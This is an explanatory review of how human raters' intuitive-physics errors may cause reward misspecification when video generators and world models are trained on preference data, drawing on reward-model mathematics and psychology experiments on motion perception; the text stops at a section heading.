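# Human raters' intuitive-physics errors as a source of reward misspecification in world models

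## How human judgements of realism become a training signal

Intuitive physics is the untaught understanding that people use to predict and judge how objects move. It lets a person catch a ball, or notice that a film stunt looks fake, without calculating anything. Companies that build video-generating AI now rely on it when they show people pairs of generated clips, ask which one moves better, and train their models on the answers. But psychologists have documented systematic errors in how people judge motion. If raters make these errors when comparing clips, a model trained on their choices could learn motion that looks right but is physically wrong. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is.

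### Video generators and world models

A video generator turns a text prompt, a still image or both into a short clip. Most current generators start from random noise and remove it in steps until frames emerge. To train one, engineers add noise to real clips, have the network predict how to recover the originals, and adjust its parameters to reduce the error. The Chinese company Tencent used roughly 800 million clips for this stage of its open model, according to the *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025). This stage doesn't use human ratings because the real clips provide the target. Engineers introduce human preferences later, during post-training.

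A world model simulates how a scene will unfold, often as video, for people to watch, planners to use or other systems to train on. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark, defines the term more narrowly as a model that predicts future observations given an action, so that a robot or other agent can compare the consequences of different actions before it moves. Even under this definition, world models overlap with video generators. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a single network that generates clips from text and also predicts what a camera would see after a given robot movement.

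How much a physical error matters depends on who uses the video. ByteDance lists advertising, visual effects and game animation among the uses of its generator in *Seedance 2.0* (2026). In an advert, a ball that falls a little slowly does no harm if no viewer minds. The same error can matter more when a robot learns from the video. NVIDIA argues for simulated worlds in *Cosmos 3* because training robots in the real one is slow, expensive and possibly dangerous. Other groups already use simulated worlds for this purpose. For *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), for example, researchers built a simulator on an earlier Cosmos model and trained it in a loop with a robot's control policy. In *What about gravity in video generation?*, Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn that unphysical clips give such learners inconsistent signals and skills that fail in reality.

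A ball released 1.5 metres above the floor lands after 0.55 seconds, or after 0.78 seconds if gravity is half its normal strength. A robot that learned its timing under the weaker gravity would reach for the ball nearly a quarter of a second after it had landed.

### One rating from start to finish

Those two falls could be a pair of generated clips showing the same tennis ball in the same kitchen, with enough furniture in view to establish the scale. The fall takes 0.55 seconds in clip A and 0.78 seconds in clip B, or about 13 and 19 frames at 24 frames per second.

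*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how people judged such pairs. The team, from the video company Kuaishou and several universities, ran 16,000 prompts through 12 generators and paired the resulting 108,000 videos into 182,000 comparisons. Professional annotators marked each pair "A wins", "tie" or "B wins", separately for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. Three people judged each pair, and a reviewer settled disagreements. The same annotators also scored every video from 1 to 5, but people can often tell which of two clips is better even when they would give both the same score, and models trained on the pairwise choices proved more accurate than models trained on the scores.

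Annotators give a single answer to the motion question, but the guidelines list six criteria for it. One is that movement "should align with natural physical laws". The other five are stability between frames, harmonious movement, clean edges, how easy the motion is to identify, and whether there is enough movement. An annotator may therefore choose clip A because of how fast the ball falls or because its outline is crisper, and the dataset does not record which.

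Some teams ask raters about physics separately. Annotators for *SoliReward* (2025) passed or failed each clip on physical plausibility, including gravity. In the human study for *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), raters chose the left clip, the right clip or neither on physics alone, then judged visual quality separately. Even a separate physics question may not catch the error in clip B. For example, both tennis balls fit the note on gravity shown to raters for the *PhyGround* (2026) benchmark, which reads "unsupported objects fall downward, projectiles follow curved trajectories, poured liquids descend". Raters also have little time to look at each clip. For *Reg-DPO* (2025), professional annotators spent about 20 seconds on each five-second video and needed about ten days for 9,788 pairs.

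The recorded choices then train a reward model, a network that takes a new clip and scores it as raters would. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two clips. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives clip A 1.2 and clip B 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 69%. If the rater chose A, the training loss is −ln(0.69), or 0.37, and training raises A's score and lowers B's slightly. If the rater chose B, the loss is −ln(0.31), or 1.17, and training lowers A's score and raises B's by a larger amount. Over many votes, the gap settles where the predicted share of raters who prefer A matches the observed share, so it stays at 0.8 if 69 raters in 100 prefer A.

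Predictions depend only on the differences between clips' scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so no value on the scale means "physically correct". A clip's score reflects how much people preferred it to the other clips they saw.

Liu and colleagues used an extended formula that also assigns a probability to ties. On a separate test set, their reward model matched the raters' preference in 74.7% of motion-quality pairs, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing. The model is useful because it can score clips that no person has watched, in the quantities needed to train a generator.

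### Updating the generator

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model as a stand-in for the raters. The generator produces clips for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring clips become more likely. To stop the generator drifting too far from what it learned in pre-training, the objective includes a penalty:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new generator ‖ original generator)

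In this expression, x is a clip and y is its prompt. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new generator's output distribution is from the original's, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each clip by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If β is 1 and the original generator produced falls A and B equally often, the new one would produce A about 2.2 times as often as B, because A's reward is 0.8 higher and e^0.8 is about 2.2. A smaller β makes the shift larger.

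Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the generator on the raters' pairs without a separate reward model, a simplification that *Implicit Preference Alignment for Human Image Animation* (2026) credits for its wide use in image and video generation. Because the reward determines the best generator, the reward can be written in terms of that generator. It equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of a clip's new probability to its original one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When this expression is put into the Bradley-Terry formula, the prompt term cancels because both clips come from the same prompt. This leaves a loss that engineers can minimise by adjusting the generator directly. Exact probabilities are impractical to compute for video, so Liu and colleagues add noise to both clips and measure how accurately the generator predicts how to remove it, compared with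 a frozen copy of the original generator. Training improves the generator's accuracy on the preferred clip relative to the rejected one, so a vote for clip A moves the generator towards the 13-frame fall.

Developers disagree about which route works better. Liu and colleagues got better results with DPO than with a method that weights training clips by their reward. ByteDance reports in *Seedance 1.0* (2025) that maximising the reward directly beat DPO and two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The choice may matter little for raters' mistakes, since both routes start from the same record of which clip people chose.

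### Who trains this way

For text-to-video generation, Tencent had annotators label pairs of clips as good, same or bad on fidelity to the prompt, motion quality and aesthetics. It applied DPO to these labels, then trained the model further online. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* says DPO came first because existing reward models could not reliably distinguish fine differences in motion.

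For *Seedance 1.0*, ByteDance asked raters to pick the best and worst videos on one named dimension, but the best could not be inferior to the worst on any other. It then trained three reward models, including one for motion, which is meant to reduce artefacts and make movement larger and more vivid, though not necessarily more accurate. For *Seedance 2.0*, evaluators tried to tell the model's clips from real footage, and the company used the results in its aesthetic tuning.

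The clearest case involving a world model is NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes post-training it by reinforcement learning on VideoAlign, the reward model that Liu and colleagues built. NVIDIA then evaluated the result by reward scores and human votes, both of which rest on viewers' preferences. Choices that Kuaishou's annotators made about clips from general-purpose video generators therefore helped shape a model intended for robots. The same reward model is one of eight objectives in *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), a generator of video with sound. Reusing a reward model saves a great deal of labelling, but it also lets the blind spots of one group of annotators affect several companies' models.

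Not every developer includes a preference-training stage. According to *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA specialised the image-to-video version of its newer world model using only ordinary fine-tuning on selected and synthetic clips. NVIDIA still advertises that version's rank on Artificial Analysis, a leaderboard built from public votes between clips. Robotics researchers have begun to collect more specialised ratings. For *WorldPhy* (2026), four annotators with robotics experience marked each generated video yes or no on six physical dimensions and on whether it followed the instruction, producing more than 12,000 ratings for a reward model.

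### Noise, insensitivity and shared bias

Reward misspecification is a gap between what the training score rewards and what the designers want, and it can be large. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026), researchers trained a generator on VideoAlign alone, a reward that includes a motion-quality score. A standard measure of how much movement the videos contained fell from 54.17 to 2.78. The reward evidently did not penalise near-still video enough, though nobody wanted it. Such a gap can come from a vague question, a reward model that fits its data poorly, or the raters' own errors. When it comes from the raters, the remedy depends on the kind of errors they make.

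Random noise is error with no consistent direction, such as when a rater looks away as the tennis ball drops or clicks the wrong button. Suppose each rater independently picks clip A, which shows the correct fall, 70% of the time. The fitted Bradley-Terry gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in A's favour. This gap is smaller than careful raters would have produced, but the order is right. More ratings also make the majority more reliable, since a majority of three raters picks A 78% of the time and a majority of fifteen picks it 95% of the time.

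Insensitivity is the failure to notice a physical error, so that correct and incorrect motion receive the same rating. If nobody can see the six-frame difference, raters call a tie or split evenly, and the gap is zero. The annotation rules for *GenRM-Flow* (2026), a reward model trained on some 80,000 motion comparisons, discard ties. Liu and colleagues keep them and train the two scores towards equality. In both cases, the reward does not depend on the speed of the fall, and the generator keeps whatever speed it learned from footage, unless speed correlates with something raters do notice. Hiring more raters with the same perceptual limits does not fix this. *PHYPROBE* (2026) cites perception research to argue that observers reliably detect only conspicuous violations. Le and colleagues take a similar view of both people and AI judges, and compute their rewards from measured motion instead.

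Shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction. Suppose that people find the slower fall more natural, and 70% choose clip B. The fitted gap is again 0.85, now in favour of half-strength gravity. A majority of three is wrong 78% of the time and a majority of fifteen 95%, so the extra ratings that reduced noise now make the wrong label more likely. The usual quality checks don't catch this error either. *GenRM-Flow* aggregated its labels by majority vote and filtered out annotations with low agreement, which is a sensible way to remove noise. But raters who share a bias agree with one another, so their wrong answers pass that filter. A generator trained on the resulting score gets a higher score for the ball that takes 0.78 seconds to land, although how far training would move it towards that slower fall depends on the strength of the optimisation and on what else the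 score rewards.

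## Four views of what ratings of physical realism are worth

The raters in the tennis ball example were hypothetical. Real raters might prefer the slower ball, fail to see the difference or pick the correct fall, and researchers hold four broad views of what their answers are worth. Few of these researchers were replying to one another. Some are psychologists thinking of laboratory subjects, and others wrote about computer animation decades before the first convincing video generators.

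### Raters share the wrong standards

The most worrying view is that people make similar errors about physics, so a model trained on their choices will learn those errors. This view draws on the heuristic account, the theory that people judge motion by simple rules that often conflict with physics. In a review of the field, *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, Vicovaro (2023) traces many of these rules to the experience of handling objects. A steel ball presses on the palm much harder than a polystyrene ball of the same size. Anyone who takes that pressure as a guide to speed will expect the steel ball to fall much faster, although without air resistance the two fall together. Nearly everyone has held heavy and light objects and could have learned the same rule from them.

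People also misjudge mass in a consistent direction after watching two objects collide. They tend to believe that the object that was moving faster beforehand is heavier, which *Testing Bayesian and heuristic predictions of mass judgments of colliding objects* calls the "motor object bias".

Le and colleagues come closest to applying such doubts to generated video. They write that neither people nor AI judges can precisely evaluate how well a clip obeys physical constraints, "apart from egregious physical law violations", and they blame this for videos that look realistic but break laws such as the conservation of momentum. Their complaint, however, is that judges miss violations, not that judges share a bias. Raters are also not the only source of physics errors. In Le and colleagues' demonstration, a generator given ordinary fine-tuning on example clips still produced a video in which a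 thrown object followed an implausible path.

No single author makes the full argument. Psychologists claim that people share errors in intuitive physics, and Le and colleagues claim that raters miss all but the worst violations of physics. The last step, that training passes shared errors on to the model, rests mainly on the mathematics of preference training.

### People judge seen motion well

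Other researchers think that people are good at judging motion they can see, and that nothing better is available. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) write in *Physion-Eval* that human judgement "remains the gold standard" for physical realism in generated video, a conclusion they reached by comparing people with AI judges. Their expert annotators had degrees in science or engineering and could replay clips in slow motion. They marked the time of each glitch to a tenth of a second and explained it in writing. Two of them worked on each video separately, and a senior annotator settled their differences. In one clip, a piece of ice sprays water for no reason and grows as it melts. The annotators caught both faults, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a problem with a shadow that wasn't there.

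This is good evidence that people beat the AI judges of early 2026, but weaker evidence that they match physical ground truth. Zhang and colleagues tested untrained viewers on a mixture of real and generated clips, but they had picked generated clips with clear physical glitches, so the test couldn't show whether viewers would notice a ball that lands six frames late. They also criticise preference ratings, in which people vote quickly between clips, for giving little insight into when and why a motion goes wrong, and they concede that judgements of perceived physical realism are "inherently subjective".

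*VIDEOPHY* (Bansal, Lin and colleagues, 2024) makes human judgement part of its definition of "physical commonsense", which a clip shows if its movements match the intuitive physics that people acquire from experience. Fourteen crowd workers who had studied physics at high school passed or failed each clip on this standard. The team considered using simulations instead, but noted that software could not reliably recover the three-dimensional shape of a scene from a single view, and that specialists usually had to tune each material's properties by hand. They also objected that a simulator only approximates the world with equations that researchers have proposed, so its output isn't ground truth either. That objection is stronger for the flow of ketchup than for a dropped tennis ball, whose fall a school formula predicts to within a few per cent.

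Bansal and colleagues also describe the physical commonsense score as a measure of whether a clip follows the laws of physics. Commonsense and physics agree in their examples, such as water flowing down from a tap or a log that keeps its shape as it floats. But where intuition is wrong, a clip could fit physical commonsense and still break the laws of physics. *VideoPhy-2*, by Bansal, Peng and colleagues, kept physical commonsense as a target for human evaluation and added judgements about specific physical rules, which help only if raters can see when a clip breaks a rule.

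The noisy-Newton account in psychology offers some support here. It holds that people have a roughly correct grasp of physical laws and err because perception is noisy or mental simulation stops early. *Reconciling intuitive physics and newtonian mechanics for colliding objects* explains people's judgements of collisions as optimal statistical inference over a Newtonian model. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* reports that people are often very accurate when they predict the paths of billiard balls, the pouring of fluids or the stability of towers. Vicovaro explains that the theory implies people should do better when they watch an animation and say whether it looks natural than when they reason about a static, abstract problem. Rating a video is the first kind of task. This support is indirect, however, because the psychologists were not writing about video generators.

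Ratings can be biased even when viewers know the correct physical laws and their perception is merely noisy. Suppose a viewer correctly expects the tennis ball to fall in 0.55 seconds and watches it take 0.78, but is unsure of the timing. If she gives equal weight to what she expects and what she sees, her best estimate is about 0.67 seconds, so she perceives only half of the error. Other viewers' estimates would shift in the same direction, so they would all underrate the fault, though they would still rank the correct fall higher.

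Some developers rely on human judgement without arguing for it. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) uses human preference as its primary evaluation measure, with twenty crowd workers comparing clips from fourteen models. The workers gave the same answer on 93.5% of repeated items, which suggests they weren't clicking carelessly but does not rule out a consistent bias.

### Ratings are coarse and mix physics with picture quality

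Those workers cast a single vote on match to the text, natural and physically plausible motion, and whether objects persisted, so nobody can separate out the physics, just as with Kuaishou's motion ratings. *PHYPROBE* raises a similar objection even to ratings meant to measure physics alone. It calls human annotation the most reliable ground truth for physical consistency, but clips with bad physics often have other visual faults too, so an annotator may respond to overall picture quality. Bansal and colleagues, who rely on such ratings, concede that people find it hard to separate these qualities.

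Scores also drift, according to *PHYPROBE*. As generators improve, raters get used to better video, and a fall that scored 4 out of 5 one year might score 3 the next. Drift should harm preference training less than benchmarks, because a vote between two clips doesn't depend on what either would have scored last year. It is harder to keep raters from mixing physical realism with picture quality. If the slower falls came from the generator with the sharper picture, raters would appear to prefer slow falls even if their intuitive physics were correct.

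The evidence for mixing is suggestive. The *PHYPROBE* team trained an evaluator on signs of physical inconsistency and found that it also predicted which videos people liked overall, with just over 70% accuracy on one benchmark, about the same as a reward model built for that purpose. Some of this overlap may arise because the training data counted blurring and inconsistent style as faults. A cleaner test would vary the physics while holding picture quality fixed, but the team knows of no benchmark with reliable human labels that does so.

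*PhyGround* also points to faults in the rating procedure. Tired annotators take shortcuts, and the order in which they see clips can affect their scores. A pass-or-fail mark doesn't distinguish a slightly bent trajectory from an object that flies upwards, and a single score for fluids can hide water that flows convincingly while some of it vanishes. The researchers therefore recruited more people and gave each of them fewer videos. Their 459 annotators rated about 13 videos apiece, compared with 1,700 for *VideoPhy-2*, and scored individual physical laws from 1 to 5. When the researchers split the ratings that passed their quality checks into two halves, the halves ranked the generators in nearly the same order, with a correlation above 0.9. The rankings are therefore reliable, but a bias shared by all the annotators would not lower the correlation.

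### Looking real is the goal

All of these arguments assume that raters are reporting on something they could get wrong. For a film or a game, the impression of realism may be all that matters. Computer-graphics researchers argued this long before AI-generated video. In *Plausible Motion Simulation for Computer Animation* (1996), Barzel and colleagues observed that simulation usually aims at accuracy, whereas animation needs "plausible" motion, "which is somewhat different".

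*Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations* (O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, 2003) gave practical reasons for departing from correct physics. A game designer may want falling objects to bounce clear of a path that characters need. An animator may drag an object to where the shot requires it and have software work out a motion that gets it there. A game may also have too little time to calculate a collision properly, so it replaces complicated objects with simple shapes such as spheres. The researchers wanted to know how far the motion in such cases could depart from physics before viewers objected. An error that nobody notices does the designer no harm and allows a wider choice of animations.

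On this view, a bias that raters share shows what the audience prefers. If 70% of viewers find the half-gravity ball more natural, a film studio has good reason to use it, and a reward model that learned their preference has learned what the studio wanted. O'Sullivan and colleagues found such lopsided preferences. For example, viewers preferred objects that moved too fast after a collision to objects that moved too slowly.

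An individual rater can still misjudge what an audience will find plausible. O'Sullivan and colleagues warned that an animator's own judgement may not produce results that a wide range of viewers find plausible. The judgement of a few professional annotators could have the same limitation.

The argument also depends on the intended use. O'Sullivan and colleagues had applications such as games in mind, and they cited a broader standard from developers of aviation and defence simulators, that a simulation should be as realistic as the user's purpose requires. A robot learning to catch needs the timing of a fall to be correct, regardless of how the fall looks to viewers. Yet the same ratings can be used for both purposes, as Kuaishou's were after NVIDIA adopted the reward model trained on them. Zhang and colleagues likewise present perceived realism as a measure of readiness for both cinema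 and robot training.

### Where the views part

Experiments could settle much of the disagreement, including whether errors persist when people see the motion. The noisy-Newton account suggests that many should shrink or disappear. Vicovaro agrees that realistic, moving displays tend to improve people's answers, but finds substantial evidence that systematic errors persist, including in ratings of how natural a motion looks. Raters of generated video always see the motion, so if seeing it did eliminate these errors, the claim that raters share the wrong standards would lose most of its support.

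The errors that survive might still be small or vary from rater to rater, but the heuristic account predicts that people will share them. Le and colleagues' argument requires only imprecision, and *PhyGround* raises concerns about individual biases in small panels. Agreement between raters can't settle whether the errors are shared. Researchers would need to alter clips with known physics in both directions and test whether people forgive a ball that falls too slowly more readily than one that falls too fast.

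Even if raters' bias is real, it might matter little compared with the cruder faults of current generators. Zhang and colleagues' annotators found at least one glitch in more than 80% of the clips they examined from five leading generators. While objects still vanish or pass through one another, a developer may gain more from ratings that catch these faults than it loses from objects falling slightly too slowly. This defence of ratings weakens as generators improve, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be subtle.

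It is also unclear how much of the raters' bias would pass through training, and the usual test of a reward model would not reveal this. *WorldPhy* tested its physical-plausibility reward model by measuring how often it predicted people's preferences, including on 50 pairs of clips from generators outside its training data. If the raters shared a mistake, a reward model that copied it would score better on this test than one that corrected it.

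Finally, the researchers disagree about whether physical measurements are better than ratings. Le and colleagues would replace ratings with quantities computed from the video, but the half-gravity ball would pass their main test, for constant acceleration, because weaker gravity is also constant. Zhang and colleagues object that methods based on tracking objects don't extend to fluids or combustion. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), a benchmark of 40 controlled tasks, scores clips by explicit measurements, which work only when the relevant evidence is visible and software can extract it reliably. Its scores agreed with human rankings more often than an AI judge's did. That is reassuring, but agreement with people can't show that a measurement is more accurate than their judgments. Only a test against known motion could show that, and the paper also tests its measurements on synthetic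 reference videos.

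## Whether people who reason wrongly about motion also misjudge it on sight

Psychologists found many of the best-known errors in intuitive physics by giving people a still diagram and asking them to draw what would happen next. Those errors matter for training only if people also make them when they watch a clip.

### Errors on paper

In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) gave 47 students diagrams of balls travelling along curved paths and asked how each ball would move once nothing forced it to curve. The correct path is always a straight line. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33% of the students drew the ball leaving a C-shaped tube on a curved path. The figure was 51% for a spiral tube and 30% for a ball whirled on a string. Most of the students (32) had completed at least one physics course at school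 or university. In interviews, some said that the tube or string gave the ball a curving "momentum" that would wear off. Medieval scholars held a similar theory, in which a moving body carries an "impetus" that keeps it moving until the impetus fades.

The straight-down belief is that an object dropped by a moving person falls vertically. Suppose a person walking at 1.4 metres per second lets go of a ball one metre above the floor. The ball keeps its forward speed, falls for 0.45 seconds and lands about 63 centimetres ahead of where it was released. In experiments that McCloskey, Washburn and Felch published in 1983, and that Vicovaro reviews, about half of the participants predicted a vertical drop. In another test, participants tried to drop a real ball on a target while walking, and about half let go directly above the target and missed.

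The percentages depend on how the experimenter poses the question. Vicovaro cites a study in which people predicted the path of water from a curved hose better than the path of a ball from a curved tube, although the physics is the same. Psychologists still disagree about what causes these errors. Shaffer, Greer and colleagues (2022) propose a single bias behind both the straight-down belief and common mistakes about pendulums in *An anti-inertial motion bias explains people discounting inertial motion of carried objects*.

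### What seeing the motion corrects

Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, asked people to choose the correct path in the curved-tube problem, showing the paths either as still pictures or as a moving ball. Adults chose correctly more often when they saw the motion. Among women who saw still pictures, a curved path was the most common choice, and some men chose one too. After seeing the ball move, no men chose a curved path, but some women still did. Physics lessons did not explain the difference between the sexes. Telling people to imagine the ball moving did not improve their answers to the still pictures, so they apparently had to see it move.

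Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*, describe a similar result for a pendulum whose string breaks at the top of its swing. The weight is at rest at that instant, so it falls straight down. People who draw the path often give it a sideways curve, but when they watch an animation of that curve they recognise it as impossible. Proffitt and Kaiser think the animation helps because it separates the swing from the fall. On paper, people have to work out for themselves what the weight is doing when the string breaks.

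Their team also put a heavy bolt in a toy boat floating in a fish tank, and asked what would happen to the water level if someone moved the bolt from the boat into the water. The level drops, because the bolt displaces its own weight in water while it is in the boat but only its own volume once it sinks. A 780-gram steel bolt, for example, displaces about 780 millilitres in the boat and 100 millilitres on the bottom. Most people said the level would stay the same. The researchers then built a tank whose level they could raise or lower as the bolt went in. Observers thought the natural outcome looked correct and their own prediction looked "highly contrived".

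Somebody who fails a physics quiz may therefore still be a good judge of a clip showing the same event. But Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, concluded that animation gives people accurate intuitions only when a single dimension of the event matters to its physics. The advantage disappears when several dimensions matter, or when the display removes or degrades the information about motion. Generated video may often degrade this information, because flicker and smearing can spoil the movement that a rater is supposed to assess.

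### Why spinning and rolling objects defeat viewers

In *Understanding natural dynamics*, Proffitt and Gilden (1989) sort motions by how many of the object's properties a viewer has to take into account. In particle motion, only the position of the centre of mass over time matters, so a physicist can treat the object as a point. In extended-body motion, other properties such as orientation and the distribution of mass also affect how the object moves.

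The same object can show particle motion or extended-body motion. A dropped spinning top is in particle motion, because its centre of mass falls exactly as it would without the spin. If the top spins on a pedestal, gravity makes its axis swing slowly sideways, which is called precession. To understand precession, a viewer has to combine the spin, the distribution of mass and the pull of gravity about the point of contact. Proffitt and Gilden argue that people instead use one salient dimension and ignore the rest, which works for most particle motion but fails for extended bodies.

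A wheel rolling down a ramp shows what a viewer would have to combine. If it rolls without slipping, its acceleration is

a = g sin θ / (1 + I / (m r²))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of the ramp, and m and r are the wheel's mass and radius. The moment of inertia, I, is larger when more of the mass lies far from the axle. For a solid disc, I is ½mr², so the disc accelerates at two-thirds of g sin θ. For a thin rim, I is mr², and the acceleration is half of g sin θ. Mass and radius cancel in both cases, so a disc that reaches the bottom in 2 seconds arrives about 0.3 seconds before a rim, whatever their sizes and weights.

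In *Understanding wheel dynamics*, Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990) asked people which of two wheels would get down a ramp first when the wheels differed in radius, mass or distribution of mass. Participants were unsure about radius and mass, which make no difference, and generally agreed that the distribution of mass was irrelevant, although it was the only property that mattered. Undergraduates made serious errors even when they watched the events. Bicycle racers and 20 high-school physics teachers had similar misunderstandings. The teachers could solve the problems if they had time and something to write on, but their immediate intuitions were no better than those of untrained students. A rater who spends 20 seconds on a clip is also relying on immediate intuition.

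The team tested viewers' sense of rotation more directly with an animated satellite made of solar panels. When a spinning satellite opens its panels, it should slow down, as a twirling skater does when stretching out both arms. Viewers judged whether each change of spin was natural or needed an unseen force. When the panels opened, they rejected only the versions in which the satellite stopped or reversed. They found it equally natural for the satellite to slow by the right amount, slow by the wrong amount, keep its speed or spin faster, which shows insensitivity to the physics rather than a shared bias.

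Proffitt and Kaiser report that people can tell speeds of rotation apart almost as well as straight-line speeds, so trouble seeing rotation isn't the reason they misjudge wheels and gyroscopes. They suggest that the visual system splits a rolling wheel's motion into the rotation of its parts around the centre and the movement of the centre across the scene. It uses the rotation to work out the object's shape, which leaves only the centre's movement for judging the physics. If they are right, sharper clips or slow-motion replay would do little to improve ratings of wheels and gyroscopes.

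### Errors that survive on screen

People misjudge some simple events even when they can see them clearly, so raters' errors are not limited to extended bodies. If they were, raters would still be reliable on a large share of everyday motion.

The best example is a marble on a curved ramp. Friction aside, its speed at any point depends on how far it has dropped since the start, not on the slope at that point. In *Misconceptions About Incline Speed for Nonlinear Slopes*, Rohrer (2002) found that most of the students questioned thought the slope did matter. The marble is fastest where the ramp levels out near the bottom, but someone with this "slope-speed belief" expects it to have slowed there.

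Rohrer (2003), in *The Natural Appearance of Unnatural Incline Speed*, then had college students watch the motion in two further experiments, and the belief persisted. According to Vicovaro, most viewers found an animated ball that followed the slope-speed rule more natural than one that moved correctly. This shared bias appears in the same kind of judgement that raters make.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Kaiser and colleagues about single dimensions. A viewer needs only the drop in height, so animation should have corrected the mistake. Proffitt and Gilden allow for some exceptions, because they found that people also err when they mistake a simple motion for a complicated one. But this makes their theory harder to use, because a researcher would have to know how raters construe an event before predicting whether they will judge it well.

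The evidence on thrown balls is more mixed. Once a ball has left the hand, nothing pushes it forward, so it slows as it rises and regains speed as it falls. In *Understanding Projectile Acceleration* (Hecht and Bertamini, 2000), 47% of 176 American undergraduates questioned on paper thought the ball would continue to speed up after release. So did 61% of 84 British psychology students who answered before seeing any drawing of the path.

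Hecht and Bertamini then animated a throw between two stick figures and had eleven observers rate its naturalness from 0 to 12. In shallow throws, launched at 10 degrees, a ball that gained forward speed just after release looked more natural than one with constant forward speed, which is the correct motion without air resistance. At 45 degrees the preference reversed. The researchers complicated the comparison by varying the strength of gravity to keep all the throws the same size on screen. Gravity in the shallow throws was between 1.4 and 5.6 metres per second squared instead of the real 9.8, so even those with constant forward speed were partly wrong.

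A later experiment used normal gravity, a launch angle of 22.5 degrees and a three-dimensional figure throwing a ball into a vat. This time the correct throw received the highest average rating, and seven of the nine observers put it first. Vicovaro's review cites the study as evidence that people still make the error when watching animations, but the stick-figure results support that claim better than the three-dimensional results do. The improved graphics may not fully explain the better judgments. Hecht and Bertamini point out that 22.5 degrees may have suggested a more casual throw, and that the changes in speed may have been too large to miss.

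Some of the bias remained even in the three-dimensional version. Among the incorrect throws, observers preferred a ball that sped up near the hand to one that slowed down there, and they gave the lowest ratings to changes of speed near the vat. This could matter for reward models because both clips in a training pair come from generators, and both may be wrong. Raters like these would choose correctly between a right throw and a wrong one, but they would also teach the reward model that errors near the hand are better than equally large errors near the vat. With nine observers, the size of that effect is very uncertain.

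Viewers also misdescribe the path of an object dropped by a moving carrier. McCloskey, Washburn and Felch showed people videos and animations of such a drop, and about half reported that the object fell vertically. They suspected that the carrier distorts the path people perceive. If viewers track the object relative to the carrier, they see it fall straight down, because both keep moving forward at the same speed.

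This needn't produce bad ratings. The participants described a path and did not choose between clips, and in such a choice their two mistakes could cancel out. A viewer who sees the correct curved fall as vertical, and who also believes that dropped objects fall vertically, should find the correct clip natural. If the object really did fall vertically, it would trail behind the carrier, and the same viewer might find that odd.

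### What each account predicts for pooled ratings

The heuristic and noisy-Newton accounts explain this mixture of good and bad judgements differently. In *On the Origins of Dynamical Awareness*, Gilden (1991) argues for the heuristic account using collisions in which a moving ball strikes a stationary one and viewers say which is heavier. Gilden argues that people apply two rules: the ball moving faster after the collision is lighter, and a ball that bounces back is lighter than the one it hit. An ideal observer would instead use the conservation of momentum.

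These rules often give the right answer, but they can conflict. Suppose a 2-kilogram ball hits a stationary 3-kilogram ball head-on and no energy is lost. The lighter ball bounces back at a fifth of its original speed, and the heavier one moves off at four-fifths of it. The bouncing rule correctly implies that the 2-kilogram ball is lighter, but the speed rule implies that the 3-kilogram ball is. Gilden and Proffitt found that viewers of such collisions all thought one ball was much heavier but disagreed about which one.

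The belief about slope and speed may come from handling objects, which press harder down a steep slope than a gentle one. Hecht and Bertamini suggest that people watching a throw treat the thrower as still having some power over the ball just after release. They reject the medieval impetus theory as an explanation because impetus can only fade, whereas their participants expected the ball to gain speed.

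On the noisy-Newton account, the mind works like the physics engine in a video game. People imprecisely estimate objects' positions and speeds, then apply roughly correct laws to work out what happens next. They repeat this with slightly different estimates and base their judgement on the range of outcomes.

The difference matters when ratings are pooled, because averaging reduces random errors but not shared ones. Suppose 25 raters each choose the speed that looks most natural for a marble at one point on a ramp, where the correct speed is 1 metre per second. If their only error is perceptual noise, their choices will scatter around 1, and with a standard deviation of 0.3 their average will typically be off by about 0.06. If they all follow the slope-speed rule, and it predicts 0.7, their average will settle near 0.7.

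Noise can also distort ratings in one direction, as in the tennis ball example, without changing which clip ranks first. If the noisy-Newton account is right, the correct motion should still receive the highest average rating, whereas if people follow a shared heuristic, they should rate a particular wrong motion higher. The results for Rohrer's marbles and the shallow throws between stick figures fit the heuristic prediction, while those for the pendulum and the three-dimensional throw fit the noisy-Newton one.

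Gilden's review of experiments on lifted weights shows that averaging across viewers can cancel large individual errors. Viewers watched someone lift a series of weights and estimated each one, and the researchers measured how steeply the estimates rose with the actual weight. A slope of 1 would be ideal. For a female lifter, individual viewers' slopes ranged from 0.49 to 1.53 but averaged 0.99. Gilden concludes that people are generally poor at the task, which is a fair description of the individuals, although their average slope for this lifter was nearly ideal. For a male lifter, the average slope was only 0.75, so viewers as a group underestimated the differences between weights.

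The two groups of viewers in the collision experiments fit neither pattern. If half think one ball is much heavier and half think the other is, their average answer is "about equal", an answer nobody gave. A majority vote would only show which rule more viewers used, and that could change from clip to clip because people tend to judge by whichever feature stands out more.

### How much of an event people simulate

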